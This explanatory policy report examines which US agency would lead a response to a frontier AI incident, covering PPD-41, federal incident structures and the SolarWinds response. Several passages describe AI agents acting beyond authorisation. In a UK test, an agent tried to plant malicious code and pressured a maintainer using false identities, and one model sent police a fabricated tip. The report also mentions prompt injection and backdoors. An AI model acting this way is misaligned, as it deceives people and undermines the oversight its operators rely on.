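# Who would lead the United States government's response to a frontier AI incident

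## What a lead agency is and what counts as a frontier AI incident

In an emergency involving an advanced AI system, the company that built it and the governor of an affected state will each want to know whom to call in the federal government and who decides what the government does. As of early December 2026, no federal agency has a standing assignment to lead the response. If the emergency also counts as a significant cyber incident, a 2016 presidential directive divides the work among the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Otherwise, the government uses its general rules for domestic emergencies, or the President picks someone to lead at the time.

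People were asking the same question about computer attacks ten years ago. Jeh Johnson, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said in July 2016 that he often heard people ask whom to contact after a cyber incident, as Federal Times (2016) reported when the White House published its directive. A single large cyber incident can still put a company under obligations to several agencies, each with its own definitions and deadlines, as SC Media's *One report, many missions* complained in September 2026.

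A developer may need to call several federal offices about an AI incident. Under federal guidance of October 2026, a developer whose AI agents have broken out of their limits should make any legally required cyber report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the developer should also volunteer the AI-specific details to the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models (CAISI, renamed CAISSI that autumn) and a centre at the National Security Agency (NSA). Receiving a report does not give an office the power to decide what happens next.

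### Four meanings of being in charge

A person who asks who is in charge may have any of four things in mind:

- the legal power to order action, for instance to make a company shut down a system or to make another department send its people;
- command of one's own staff, as the director of the FBI has over FBI agents;
- coordination, which means bringing the agencies together, settling on objectives with them, finding the gaps and sending disputes upward;
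- speaking for the government, so that the public hears one federal account.

A lead federal agency coordinates the response and often speaks for the government, but the title usually brings no new legal power to order anyone else to act. Robert Roller, a planning chief at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), explained why in the trade journal Domestic Preparedness. Each department draws its emergency powers from its own statutes and directives, which usually do not let one cabinet secretary direct the work of another. He cites the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, as a well-known exception. Once the President has declared a disaster or emergency under it, FEMA can issue a "mission assignment" that gives another agency a specific job and pays for it from the Disaster Relief Fund. Outside the Act, departments mostly help each other by agreement and reimburse the cost.

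The 2016 cyber directive, Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), follows the usual pattern. The White House published it as *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), and it makes each lead responsible for coordinating one kind of work. It also provides for a temporary group of agencies that is "not to alter agency authorities or leadership, oversight, or command responsibilities". Each department keeps operational control of its own assets unless the agency heads agree otherwise. If other agencies won't give a lead what it needs, the lead can recommend it to a White House interagency committee that supports the National Security Council. So even with a lead in place, the President's staff may end up deciding what the agencies cannot settle themselves.

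The difference between coordinating a response and giving orders could matter more in an AI emergency than in most cyberattacks. The urgent step may be source containment, which means stopping, isolating or restricting the AI system that is causing the harm. That system will often be running on the developer's computers or a cloud company's, and a lead agency would still need a statute, a court order or the company's consent to have it switched off.

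On paper, the lead agency usually both coordinates the response and speaks for the government. In 2016, President Obama signed a second directive, PPD-44, on how a lead agency should manage a domestic incident. According to Roller, the lead appoints a senior official, decides which agencies need to take part, sets objectives and priorities, works with states and private companies, and serves as principal spokesperson. The two jobs were split during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was the lead agency but had no confirmed secretary yet, so Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, spoke for the government. She had no control over the HHS officials acting under their own statutes, and the after-action report recorded coordination problems as a result.

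Officials had drawn from such episodes the rule of thumb that the lead should go to the agency with the most legal authority over that type of incident, and PPD-44 reflects this rule. It works well when a statute already points to one department, but it helps less with AI, where several departments hold the relevant powers. The White House first gave PPD-44 to only a small group of agencies, and Roller writes that many of the people responsible for carrying it out could not get a copy.

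### How the federal government normally organises a response

Emergency response usually starts locally. Emergency managers say that a response is "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported" (Congressional Research Service, *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*, 2026). The general plan for the federal part is the National Response Framework, which describes how federal, state, tribal and local governments work with private companies in any kind of disaster. FEMA released its fourth edition in October 2019. One of the framework's principles is unity of effort through unified command. According to FEMA's course on the framework, this means that the organisations responsible for an incident agree on common objectives and pursue them together, while each keeps its own chain of command, so no single commander is in charge of everyone.

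Sector agencies, each responsible for one part of the country's critical infrastructure, add knowledge of particular industries. The Treasury covers finance, the Department of Energy covers energy, and the Environmental Protection Agency covers water. The list in PPD-41 has no entry for AI. A company that develops AI models would fit most naturally under information technology, which DHS covers, but if an AI system disrupted banks, the Treasury would be involved too.

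Money and mission assignments depend on a Stafford Act declaration, which the President has sole discretion to make. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act covers natural disasters, as well as fires, floods and explosions from any cause. An AI failure that blew up a chemical plant could fit that description, but the theft of an AI model fits it poorly. Presidents have stretched the law before. Jimmy Carter declared emergencies over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in 1978 and the arrival of Cuban refugees in 1980. Both decisions set off a dispute about whether catastrophes without a natural cause belonged under the law.

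FEMA can also help without a declaration if the President or the Secretary of Homeland Security asks it to, and it did so eleven times in 2022 and 2023. It is uncertain how long FEMA will be able to do this. A presidential review council delivered its recommendations for the agency in May 2026, and bills in Congress range from making it an independent cabinet-level agency to abolishing it.

There is also a general default. In 2003 President George W. Bush signed Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5 (HSPD-5), which makes the Secretary of Homeland Security the principal federal official for domestic incidents. The secretary coordinates the federal response if any one of four conditions holds:

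- another federal agency asks for the secretary's assistance;
- state and local authorities have more than they can handle and ask for federal help;
- more than one federal department has become substantially involved;
- the President directs the secretary to take over.

Almost any serious AI incident would meet the condition that several departments be involved, so on a literal reading the government already has a coordinator for one. That reading has little support in practice. Roller found that since 2009 no Secretary of Homeland Security had taken overall responsibility for a major incident outside the department's core missions. HSPD-5 also leaves every other agency's legal powers unchanged and includes no power to issue mission assignments.

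### Three classes of frontier AI incident

A frontier AI incident is an event in which someone steals or attacks one of the most capable AI models, someone uses such a model to do serious harm, or such a model takes harmful action that nobody instructed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that houses CAISI, has used two broader categories. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, separates incidents in which AI is the object, because someone attacks it, from those in which AI is the subject, because its use or failure causes the harm. The second category combines misuse and malfunction. Separating them helps in deciding who should lead, because misuse leaves a human culprit for investigators to find, while a malfunction may not.

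Attacks and thefts are the class of incident closest to ordinary cybersecurity. An intruder might copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Attackers can also corrupt the data a model learns from, tamper with the software or chips it depends on, or plant instructions in text it will read (prompt injection). Raunak and Cihon took their working definition of this class from a federal cybersecurity playbook. It covers an occurrence that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. PPD-41 was written for crimes of this sort, although the stolen property is new.

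Misuse covers a wider range of events. Raunak and Cihon's list includes a state that runs offensive cyber operations through many accounts with an AI provider, and a criminal who uses a model to help make a biological weapon. The cyber operations damage somebody's network, so they fall under the cyber rules. The weapons case is a biological emergency, in which every computer may have worked exactly as its owner intended.

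The remaining class is the control incident. On 16 October 2026 CAISI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA published guidance for organisations that train and test highly capable AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The official term in it is "SI control incident", because an executive order has told agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explained. The definition, which National Law Review sets out, has three parts:

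- one or more agents take significant actions;
- the actions are uninstructed;
- the actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit, with which the operator defines the task or keeps humans in oversight of it.

An event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it is a near-miss.

A British test from July 2026 gives an idea of what the agencies had in mind. The UK's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions in the real world. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* pointed out that the figure doesn't show how often commercial products take such actions, because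 the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. Investigators found no resulting harm.

The agencies contrasted a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with a cybersecurity incident as defined in federal law, in which a computer system or its information is the target. Developers had asked for something similar. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST the existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST has since begun to consider splitting its main incident-response guide in the same way, with one part on cyber incidents that involve AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

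A single event can be both kinds of incident. If an agent breaks into another company's network, the developer has a control incident and the other company has an intrusion. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga argued that the October guidance serves the developer but neglects the victim, which should report the break-in to CISA and law enforcement as it would any other. He found that four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and that about half involved actions that reached an outside party. He sells security services and the count is his own, but if it is even roughly right, the overlap is common.

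PPD-41 can cover such overlaps because it defines a cyber incident by the danger to computers and the information on them, and does not require a human attacker. Other control incidents fit this definition poorly. The examples in the October guidance include moving physical machinery without authorisation, making unauthorised payments and contacting outsiders. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip, which TechRadar reported went undetected for 72 days. The tip did not clearly endanger any computer.

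The guidance's word "uninstructed" also excludes actions directed by the operator or "any adversarial source". If an outsider hijacks an agent by prompt injection, or someone has built a hidden backdoor into the model, the agencies treat what the agent then does as instructed and class the event as an attack on AI. The distinction makes sense to an investigator, who would look for a person in one case and for a flaw in training or testing in the other. It is much less useful on the first day, because a hijacked agent and one acting uninstructed may look identical to the victim. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It advises organisations to settle beforehand who makes the decisions during an incident, and to plan what to do with the system while the cause is still unknown.

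## Presidential Policy Directive 41: three leads for three kinds of work

President Obama signed PPD-41 on 26 July 2016, after two intrusions that had each drawn in several parts of the federal government. In November 2014 hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea destroyed data at Sony Pictures Entertainment and leaked its internal files. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people. Federal Times reported that by 2016 lawmakers and security experts were criticising the administration for lacking a comprehensive policy for responding to such attacks.

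When Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, announced the directive at a cybersecurity conference, she also raised the question Jeh Johnson kept hearing about whom a company should call. According to MeriTalk, a hearing on small-business cybersecurity earlier that month had shown that many firms did not know which office to try first. PPD-41 made only a small change here, requiring the Justice Department and DHS to maintain a public fact sheet on how to reach the relevant agencies. Most of the directive covers how the agencies divide the work once somebody has called.

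### What counts as a significant cyber incident

The directive's principles apply to every cyber incident, whether the network belongs to the government or to a company. The directive designates lead agencies and sets up special coordination arrangements only for significant incidents.

In the text that the White House published, a cyber incident is an event on or through a computer network that actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of any of the following:

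- computers;
- information or communications systems or networks;
- physical or virtual infrastructure that computers or information systems control;
- information held on any of these.

The definition therefore covers stolen data as well as a pump or power turbine with a computerised control system. The word "imminently" lets agencies treat something as an incident before any damage occurs. A vulnerability can also count if someone could exploit it, whether it lies in an organisation's software, security procedures or internal controls.

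A significant cyber incident is one that is likely to result in demonstrable harm to at least one of these:

- the national security interests, foreign relations or economy of the United States;
- the public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety of the American people.

Related incidents can qualify together even if none would alone, which matters when one group breaks into hundreds of organisations and does modest harm at each. The test depends on likely consequences, so agencies can apply it before they know who the attacker is.

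Under the directive's annex, an incident on a federal network also automatically counts as a significant cyber incident if it is a "major incident" under federal information-security law and White House budget office guidance.

### The lines of effort and their leads

PPD-41 divides the response into concurrent lines of effort. Three apply to every incident, and a fourth applies when the victim is a federal agency.

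| Line of effort | Main work | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Investigating, collecting evidence, attributing the incident, disrupting whoever caused it | Justice Department, through the FBI and the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force |
| Asset response | Helping victims protect their systems, finding others at risk, limiting the spread | DHS, today through CISA |
| Intelligence support | Sharing and analysing intelligence, finding gaps in knowledge | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center |
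| Affected agency's own response | Keeping operations going, meeting legal duties, dealing with staff, press and Congress | The agency that suffered the incident |

The directive puts the Justice Department in charge of threat response because significant cyber incidents often involve at least the possibility of a foreign state or some other national security connection, and the FBI handles both crime and counterintelligence. James Trainor, then head of the FBI's cyber division, welcomed the directive for codifying a role the bureau already saw as its own. Threat response also includes "developing and executing courses of action to mitigate the immediate threat", which is the closest the directive comes to source containment.

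The directive assigned asset response to the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, a DHS operations centre, because CISA did not exist until 2018. Besides helping the first victim, asset responders have to find other organisations with the same weakness and judge whether the damage could cascade through a sector or region. When the directive came out, Jeh Johnson, the Secretary of Homeland Security, explained the two jobs by comparison with an ordinary crime: threat response hunts for the culprit, while asset response helps the victim find the intruder on its system, repair the damage and keep it from spreading to others.

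When the victim is a private company, the government usually leaves it to manage its own business, customers and legal exposure. The sector agency coordinates federal efforts to understand how the disruption affects the industry. Under the directive, federal responders are also to protect the victim's sensitive information and generally defer to the victim on notifying other companies and the public. If the government has a significant interest in speaking publicly, responders are to coordinate with the victim as far as possible.

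If criminals locked the computers of a large hospital chain and demanded a ransom, the FBI would try to trace the gang and find its other victims. CISA would meanwhile help the hospitals restore their systems and warn other hospitals about the flaw the gang had used. Intelligence analysts would assemble what the government knew about the gang, and HHS, as the sector agency, would work out how the closures affected patient care. The hospital chain would still run its own recovery.

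PPD-41 names no overall lead for the three kinds of work. The FBI might want a hospital to leave a server untouched as evidence while CISA wants the hospital to wipe and rebuild it. The directive's principle for such cases is to balance the needs of the investigation and national security against public health and a quick return to normal operations, but it gives neither agency the authority to decide how.

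The same division appears in CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft of the plan that puts the directive into practice. The draft's reason is that no single agency can meet all the needs of a response. Under the draft, the leads decide when and how to carry out response activities "in coordination with one another", and with the Cyber UCG if one exists. CISA may act as the Cyber UCG's executive secretariat, an administrative role with no authority over the other members.

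The annex puts the Secretary of Defense in charge of both threat and asset response on the military's information network, and the Director of National Intelligence in charge of both on the intelligence agencies' systems. Each official already has authority over the organisations whose network is under attack. Nobody in the government has such authority over a private company's network, or over all the agencies that would help the company.

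### Coordination at the White House, among agencies and in the field

The Cyber Response Group, a National Security Council (NSC) committee, is responsible for national policy, and a lead can take an unmet request to it. The White House's *Annex for Presidential Policy Directive* lists the departments whose senior representatives generally take part: State, the Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. It also lists the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Secret Service, the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The chair can invite the Federal Communications Commission when circumstances call for it.

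The group receives regular updates on significant incidents, settles disputes that the agencies cannot resolve, and considers what the government should say in public. When a decision needs higher authority, the group makes a recommendation to the NSC's Deputies Committee, which brings together the second-ranking officials of the main departments. It must also work with the NSC's groups on counterterrorism and domestic resilience when an incident involves their fields.

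The annex makes the President's Cybersecurity Coordinator "or an equivalent successor" chair of the group. The first Trump administration abolished that post in 2018. CISA's 2024 draft lists only the Executive Office of the President as the group's lead organisation, so it is unclear from the published documents which official would chair it today.

Agencies coordinate operations in two ways. First, each agency that regularly sits on the Cyber Response Group must have "enhanced coordination procedures", a plan for handling an incident too large for its normal staff. When an agency activates its plan, it brings in dedicated leaders, extra people, and separate rooms and communications. Each agency must also have a trained senior executive ready to represent it, and a sector agency needs one for every sector it covers. Second, agencies work together on a single incident through the Cyber UCG.

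FBI and DHS representatives in the field must coordinate with each other and with the victim, and they may work from the victim's premises. Leadership on site is therefore split in the same way as at their headquarters.

### How a Cyber UCG starts and ends

An incident can be significant without a Cyber UCG ever forming. The directive makes the group the primary method of coordination among agencies for significant incidents, but it also specifies what brings one into being. Any one of these is enough:

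- the NSC's Principals Committee, made up of cabinet-level officials, directs it;
- the NSC's Deputies Committee directs it;
- the Cyber Response Group directs it;
- two or more of the agencies that generally take part in the Cyber Response Group, including relevant sector agencies, request it;
- a significant cyber incident affects certain owners or operators of critical infrastructure whom the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified in advance.

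The last case covers only infrastructure where a cyber incident could reasonably cause catastrophic regional or national effects on public health or safety, economic security or national security. Under the directive's wording, this trigger is automatic, and a Cyber UCG "shall also be formed" once a significant incident affects an operator on the Secretary's list. CISA's 2024 draft describes the same trigger as a determination by the Secretary, which seems to leave more room for judgement. A request from two agencies needs no White House approval, so the FBI and CISA could start a group on their own.

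The three lead agencies normally sit on every Cyber UCG. Sector agencies join if the incident affects or is likely to affect their sectors, and the group can add other federal agencies, states, foreign governments, nongovernmental organisations and private companies as needed. The 2024 draft, however, provides for non-federal members only "in limited circumstances".

Once formed, the group must make sure all the appropriate agencies take part. It coordinates their priorities and plans for response and recovery, speeds the sharing of intelligence among them, and keeps what they tell victims and the public accurate and consistent. Each participating agency must assign senior executives, staff and resources to carry out its share.

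When a cyber incident has physical effects, PPD-41 requires the Cyber UCG to form a combined group with whichever lead agency or coordination group is managing those effects under the National Response Framework. The directive does not name a head for the combined group. CISA's draft explicitly covers only the cyber part of such an incident. If an attack stopped a city's water supply, for example, the people managing the shortage would generally work through a separate coordination group under HSPD-5, the general directive on domestic incidents.

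The Cyber UCG must dissolve when the threat and asset response no longer requires enhanced coordination procedures, or when the remaining work no longer needs the authorities, capabilities or resources of more than one agency. The chair of the Cyber Response Group must then order a review of how the Cyber UCG performed and have a report ready for the group within 30 days. Agencies must change their plans and procedures where the report shows a need. The directive does not require the report to be published. The SolarWinds intrusion of 2020 later tested these arrangements.

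### What the directive leaves unchanged

A presidential policy directive is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. It can tell agencies how to use the powers they already have, but only Congress can give them new powers over private companies. PPD-41 provides that nothing in it "alters, supersedes, or limits" the authorities of federal agencies. Two days after the signing, the law firm Crowell & Moring told its clients in *Presidential Policy Directive Lays Groundwork for National Incident Response Plan* (2016) that the directive did not expand existing legal requirements.

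The lead for a line of effort has four duties under the directive. It coordinates the agencies working on that line, aligns their work with the rest of the Cyber UCG and with the victims, recommends extra federal resources or action to the Cyber Response Group, and deals with victims through the Cyber UCG. None of these duties includes giving orders to another agency. Agencies share people or equipment only by agreement, for instance under the Economy Act of 1932, which lets one agency pay another for work.

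When a significant incident on federal networks affects services to the public or several agencies, the agency that owns an affected system decides whether it is safe to restart. The White House budget office and the leads for threat and asset response must promptly send that agency a written recommendation, with any caveats, but the agency can decline to follow it. If a lead cannot overrule another department about that department's own computers, the title alone gives it even less authority over a private company's. CISA's draft likewise describes the national plan as voluntary for everyone outside the federal government.

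Congress has since given CISA, the lead for asset response, more money and a firmer legal basis for coordinating. Under the Cyber Response and Recovery Act of 2021, the Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a significant incident in consultation with the National Cyber Director, after finding that the incident is significant and that the resources otherwise available are likely to be insufficient. CISA then coordinates every federal agency's asset response to that incident and can pay for certain work from a dedicated fund. The declaration lapses after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it. Law enforcement agencies still run their own investigations, and CISA only coordinates with them.

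Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman who co-founded the Congressional Cybersecurity Caucus, praised the administration in 2016 for writing its policy down before it left office. But he argued that the directive would not be enough unless Congress also provided resources for cybersecurity and kept the law up to date with the technology.

### The severity scale

The White House released the Cyber Incident Severity Schema alongside the directive to give agencies a common way to decide whether an incident is significant. The schema has six levels, each with a general definition.

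| Level | Name | General definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | An unsubstantiated or inconsequential event |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence |
| 2 | Medium | May affect one or more of these interests |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on one or more of them |
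| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties |
| 5 | Emergency | An imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or the lives of Americans |

An incident at Level 3 or above is a significant cyber incident. Levels 2 and 3 differ mostly in probability, since a Level 2 incident *may* affect an important interest and a Level 3 incident is *likely* to. In the first hours, officials may not know enough to tell which level applies.

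Nathaniel Gleicher, a former director of cybersecurity policy at the NSC, thought the scale was the most interesting part of the new policy. He told Federal Times that without a common baseline, organisations disagree about whether it is worse to lose millions of dollars, expose thousands of people's data or suffer massive embarrassment. He guessed that the theft and leak of the Democratic National Committee's emails, then in the news, would rate as Level 3. If he was right, harm to public confidence is enough to make an incident significant, even if it disables no infrastructure.

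Agencies rate incidents on the scale by qualitative judgement, without a numerical score. According to the CISA draft, they must weigh an incident's scope and scale and what they have observed on the network. They also consider the effect on the country, threat intelligence, the geopolitical context and the expertise of the sector agencies. Many of those sector agencies have made their own versions of the scale since 2016, and the draft warns that an incident might rate differently in different sectors.

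Under the draft, the agencies in the Cyber Response Group set the level by consensus, and the NSC decides if they disagree. The draft's procedures begin to apply at Level 2, where the agencies may use some of the coordinating bodies. At Level 3 or above, they would typically use all of them. Even once an incident reaches Level 3, the agencies decide separately whether to create a Cyber UCG, after considering how complex the coordination will be and how many agencies it will involve.

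### The national plan and its unfinished update

PPD-41 gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to submit a national cyber incident response plan, working with the Attorney General, the Secretary of Defense and the sector agencies. DHS had produced a first draft in 2009 but finalised the plan only after Obama's order, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Releases Final National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which CISA dates to 2016, explains how federal agencies, states and companies are to organise themselves under the directive.

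The plan soon became outdated as Congress created CISA in 2018 and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) in 2021. The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy called for an update. That October, CISA's *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023) set the end of 2024 as the date for approving and publishing it.

CISA instead released a draft for public comment on 16 December 2024, two weeks before that deadline. It had written the draft with ONCD and through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with private companies. According to CISA's press release, the main changes were to define how organisations outside the federal government can take part, simplify the text and arrange it by the stages of an incident, revise it to reflect changes in law and policy, and set a regular cycle of future updates.

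The draft divides a response into detection and response phases and sets out who makes each main decision. It keeps the PPD-41 leads and does not add an overall lead. It also does not give detailed steps. CISA describes it as a flexible framework because, in its view, every incident is different, and the agency planned to write separate procedures for particular sectors and contingencies later.

CISA first set a deadline of 15 January 2025 for comments, according to the American Hospital Association's *CISA seeks comments on updated National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, but accepted them until 14 February, after President Trump had taken office. In August 2025 CISA's web page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)* still offered only the draft and the 2016 plan. In June 2026 the trade news site CyberScoop's page of coverage of the plan still listed only Bracken's *CISA pitches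 updated cyber incident response plan as an 'agile, actionable' framework* (2024), published the day the draft was released.

CISA published a new strategy for its own work in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (2026), the agency promised modernised planning and exercises and gave itself 180 days to submit an implementation plan. That report does not mention the national plan. As of early December 2026, no public record shows that CISA finished or formally abandoned its update of the national plan. The last final version known to the public is therefore still the 2016 plan, which predates CISA, ONCD and the 2021 law on significant incidents.

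### Whether PPD-41 is still in force

A presidential directive normally stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, unless it has an end date or a later president revokes or replaces it. PPD-41 has no end date, and CISA still treated it as the governing policy in the December 2024 draft.

The second Trump administration planned to re-examine PPD-41, including its lead agencies and coordination structures, according to four people familiar with the plans. DiMolfetta cited them in *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, ahead of a new national cyber strategy then due in January 2026. Officials also planned to revisit a classified document on who may launch cyber operations and a memorandum on protecting critical infrastructure.

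The White House released the strategy on 6 March 2026. It has six broad pillars, from deterring adversaries to training a cyber workforce, and the administration intends to carry them out through later policies. Mondaq's *White House's New Cyber Strategy And Executive Order Seek To Deter Adversaries* found relatively few details in it about how they would work.

PPD-41 is probably still in force. No public record shows that the administration completed its review of the directive, or that the President has revised or revoked it. But presidents do not publish every national security directive, so an unpublished one could have replaced it. Unless one has, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would still be the leads for a significant cyber incident in December 2026.

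## The directive in use: SolarWinds in 2020 and Colonial Pipeline in 2021

According to a source quoted in CyberScoop's *White House activates cyber emergency response under Obama-era directive*, the first Trump administration had used Cyber UCGs several times by December 2020, but officials rarely acknowledged them. The White House did announce the group formed that month to respond to the SolarWinds intrusion, and auditors later described its work. Five months later, a criminal attack on Colonial Pipeline led to a fuel shortage, which the Cyber UCG is not built to handle.

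### How SolarWinds came to light

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells software called Orion that organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. The fullest public account of the incident is *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Intruders broke into SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019. From February 2020 they hid a backdoor in Orion updates, which the company unknowingly offered to customers from late March to early June. After a customer installed an update, the backdoor lay dormant for about two weeks. It then sent information about the customer's systems to the intruders, who decided which victims to pursue. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

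SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update, but that the intruders went on to compromise fewer than 100. Those were targets of high intelligence value, and an NSC official told GAO that they included nine federal agencies.

No federal agency found the campaign first. The security firm FireEye discovered evidence of it in November 2020, after the same intruders had broken into its own systems, and disclosed it in December. The government then moved quickly:

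- On 13 December CISA issued an emergency directive telling civilian agencies to disconnect or power down affected Orion systems.
- On 14 December the NSC's Cyber Response Group met to discuss the intrusion.
- On 15 December an NSC spokesman announced a Cyber UCG, as Washington Examiner's *National Security Council sets up coordinated government response to SolarWinds hack* (2020) reported. Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, cut short a trip to Europe to deal with the incident.
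- On 16 December the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced the group in a joint statement, which Marañon (2020), in *Document*, reproduced.

By December 2020, the intruders had been inside some agencies' networks for months, so a clearer chain of command then could not have recovered what they had already copied.

CISA could give this order because federal information-security law lets DHS direct civilian agencies to protect their systems, not because it was the lead for asset response. The order did not apply to private companies or require the Defense Department to report to CISA.

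### The Cyber UCG at work

The group consisted of the three lead agencies, with support from the NSA, according to CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021). They divided the work as planned. The FBI investigated, looked for victims and sent its Cyber Action Team to collect evidence. CISA gave technical help and released a free tool for spotting the intruders' activity. The intelligence office looked for gaps in what the government knew and sent the NSC a daily report. The NSC met with the group weekly, and the agencies met among themselves every day at first and later a few times a week.

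An anonymous official who attended the Cyber Response Group's meeting on 14 December told CyberScoop that there was "no internal jockeying" and that agencies were working out the lines of effort and who would lead them. PPD-41 had already named the main leads, so the official may have meant narrower tasks. This is a single remark from the first days of the response, but GAO also recorded no dispute over which agency should investigate and which should help victims.

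In early March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that attackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software. The White House later tied the attackers to China's Ministry of State Security. A second Cyber UCG first met on 16 March, almost two weeks after CISA had ordered civilian agencies to patch or disconnect their Exchange servers. It had the same federal members as the first, and about ten companies joined as formal partners. Companies had taken part in the SolarWinds response without that status.

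Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, stood down both groups on 19 April 2021. She explained in the White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) that far more organisations had patched their systems, the number of victims had fallen, and agencies would handle the rest through standard procedures. In June CISA was still helping several agencies remove the SolarWinds intruders, and in August it was still checking whether agencies had completed the required steps.

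### The missing cyber coordinator

The White House abolished the post of Cybersecurity Coordinator in May 2018, after Rob Joyce left it, and the Cyber Response Group thereby lost its designated chair. An aide to John Bolton, then national security adviser, told NSC staff that the purpose was to "streamline authority" for the council's senior directors, according to IAPP's *Trump administration scraps top cybersecurity position*. Two of those directors took over the coordinator's work. Inside Cybersecurity quoted an NSC spokesman as saying that they sat six feet apart and could coordinate in real time.

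Gregory Touhill, a former federal chief information security officer, said it was unclear who would take over as chair. *RIP Cyber Coordinator*, an opinion piece by a former White House official in The Cipher Brief, predicted that the government would feel the loss soonest in responding to incidents. It also predicted that the White House would have a weaker process for balancing the departments against one another, so whichever department had the most influence with the President would tend to get its way.

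GAO's *Clarity of Leadership Urgently Needed to Fully Implement the National Strategy* (2020) was published three months before the SolarWinds discovery. When GAO asked who had inherited the coordinator's duties, NSC staff named the senior director of the council's cyber directorate but did not describe the duties. GAO concluded that it remained unclear which official was responsible for carrying out the national cyber strategy, and suggested that Congress consider creating a White House leadership post with real authority, for example over budgets.

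That audit was about the strategy, so it does not establish that the Cyber Response Group had no chair in December 2020. The group met the day after CISA's order. If the NSC staff's answer was accurate, the cyber directorate's senior director probably chaired the meeting, but neither CyberScoop nor GAO names the chair. Outsiders could not easily tell who at the White House, below the national security adviser, was responsible for the response, but the evidence does not show that the missing post slowed it.

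Mark Montgomery, an adviser to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a cyber policy panel created by Congress, told CyberScoop that the government was not organised to defend itself. He wanted a Senate-confirmed National Cyber Director and authority for CISA to search federal networks for malicious software. His argument was more about preventing and detecting intrusions, which depends on years of preparation, than about who should run the response to a known intrusion.

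### The demand for a single leader

The administration changed during the response. On 9 February 2021, almost three weeks after President Biden took office, the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote to the heads of the four agencies involved to complain that nobody was in charge (Warner and Rubio 2021). They wrote that the agencies' briefings conveyed "a disjointed and disorganized response", and they feared that tasks outside each agency's central role would be neglected. They wanted a leader who could coordinate the response, set priorities and direct resources.

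The senators pointed out that PPD-41 lets agencies agree to shift operational control of their staff and equipment, and urged the agencies to do so and name a leader. They read the directive correctly, but the director of the FBI, for instance, would have had to agree to put some of the bureau's staff under someone else.

Within hours, an NSC spokeswoman replied that Neuberger had been running the interagency work "since day one", according to Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021). A statement the next day listed the work under way: cleaning up the compromised agencies, fixing problems in the government's incident response and its partnership with companies, and studying how to prevent similar intrusions. The senators welcomed the news that the administration had "selected" her.

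Both accounts may be true, since Neuberger could have been leading the meetings for weeks without the senators knowing. They addressed their letter to the four agency heads, copied National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan, and did not mention Neuberger. If the two senior members of the committee overseeing intelligence did not know who led the response, other outsiders would have been unlikely to find out.

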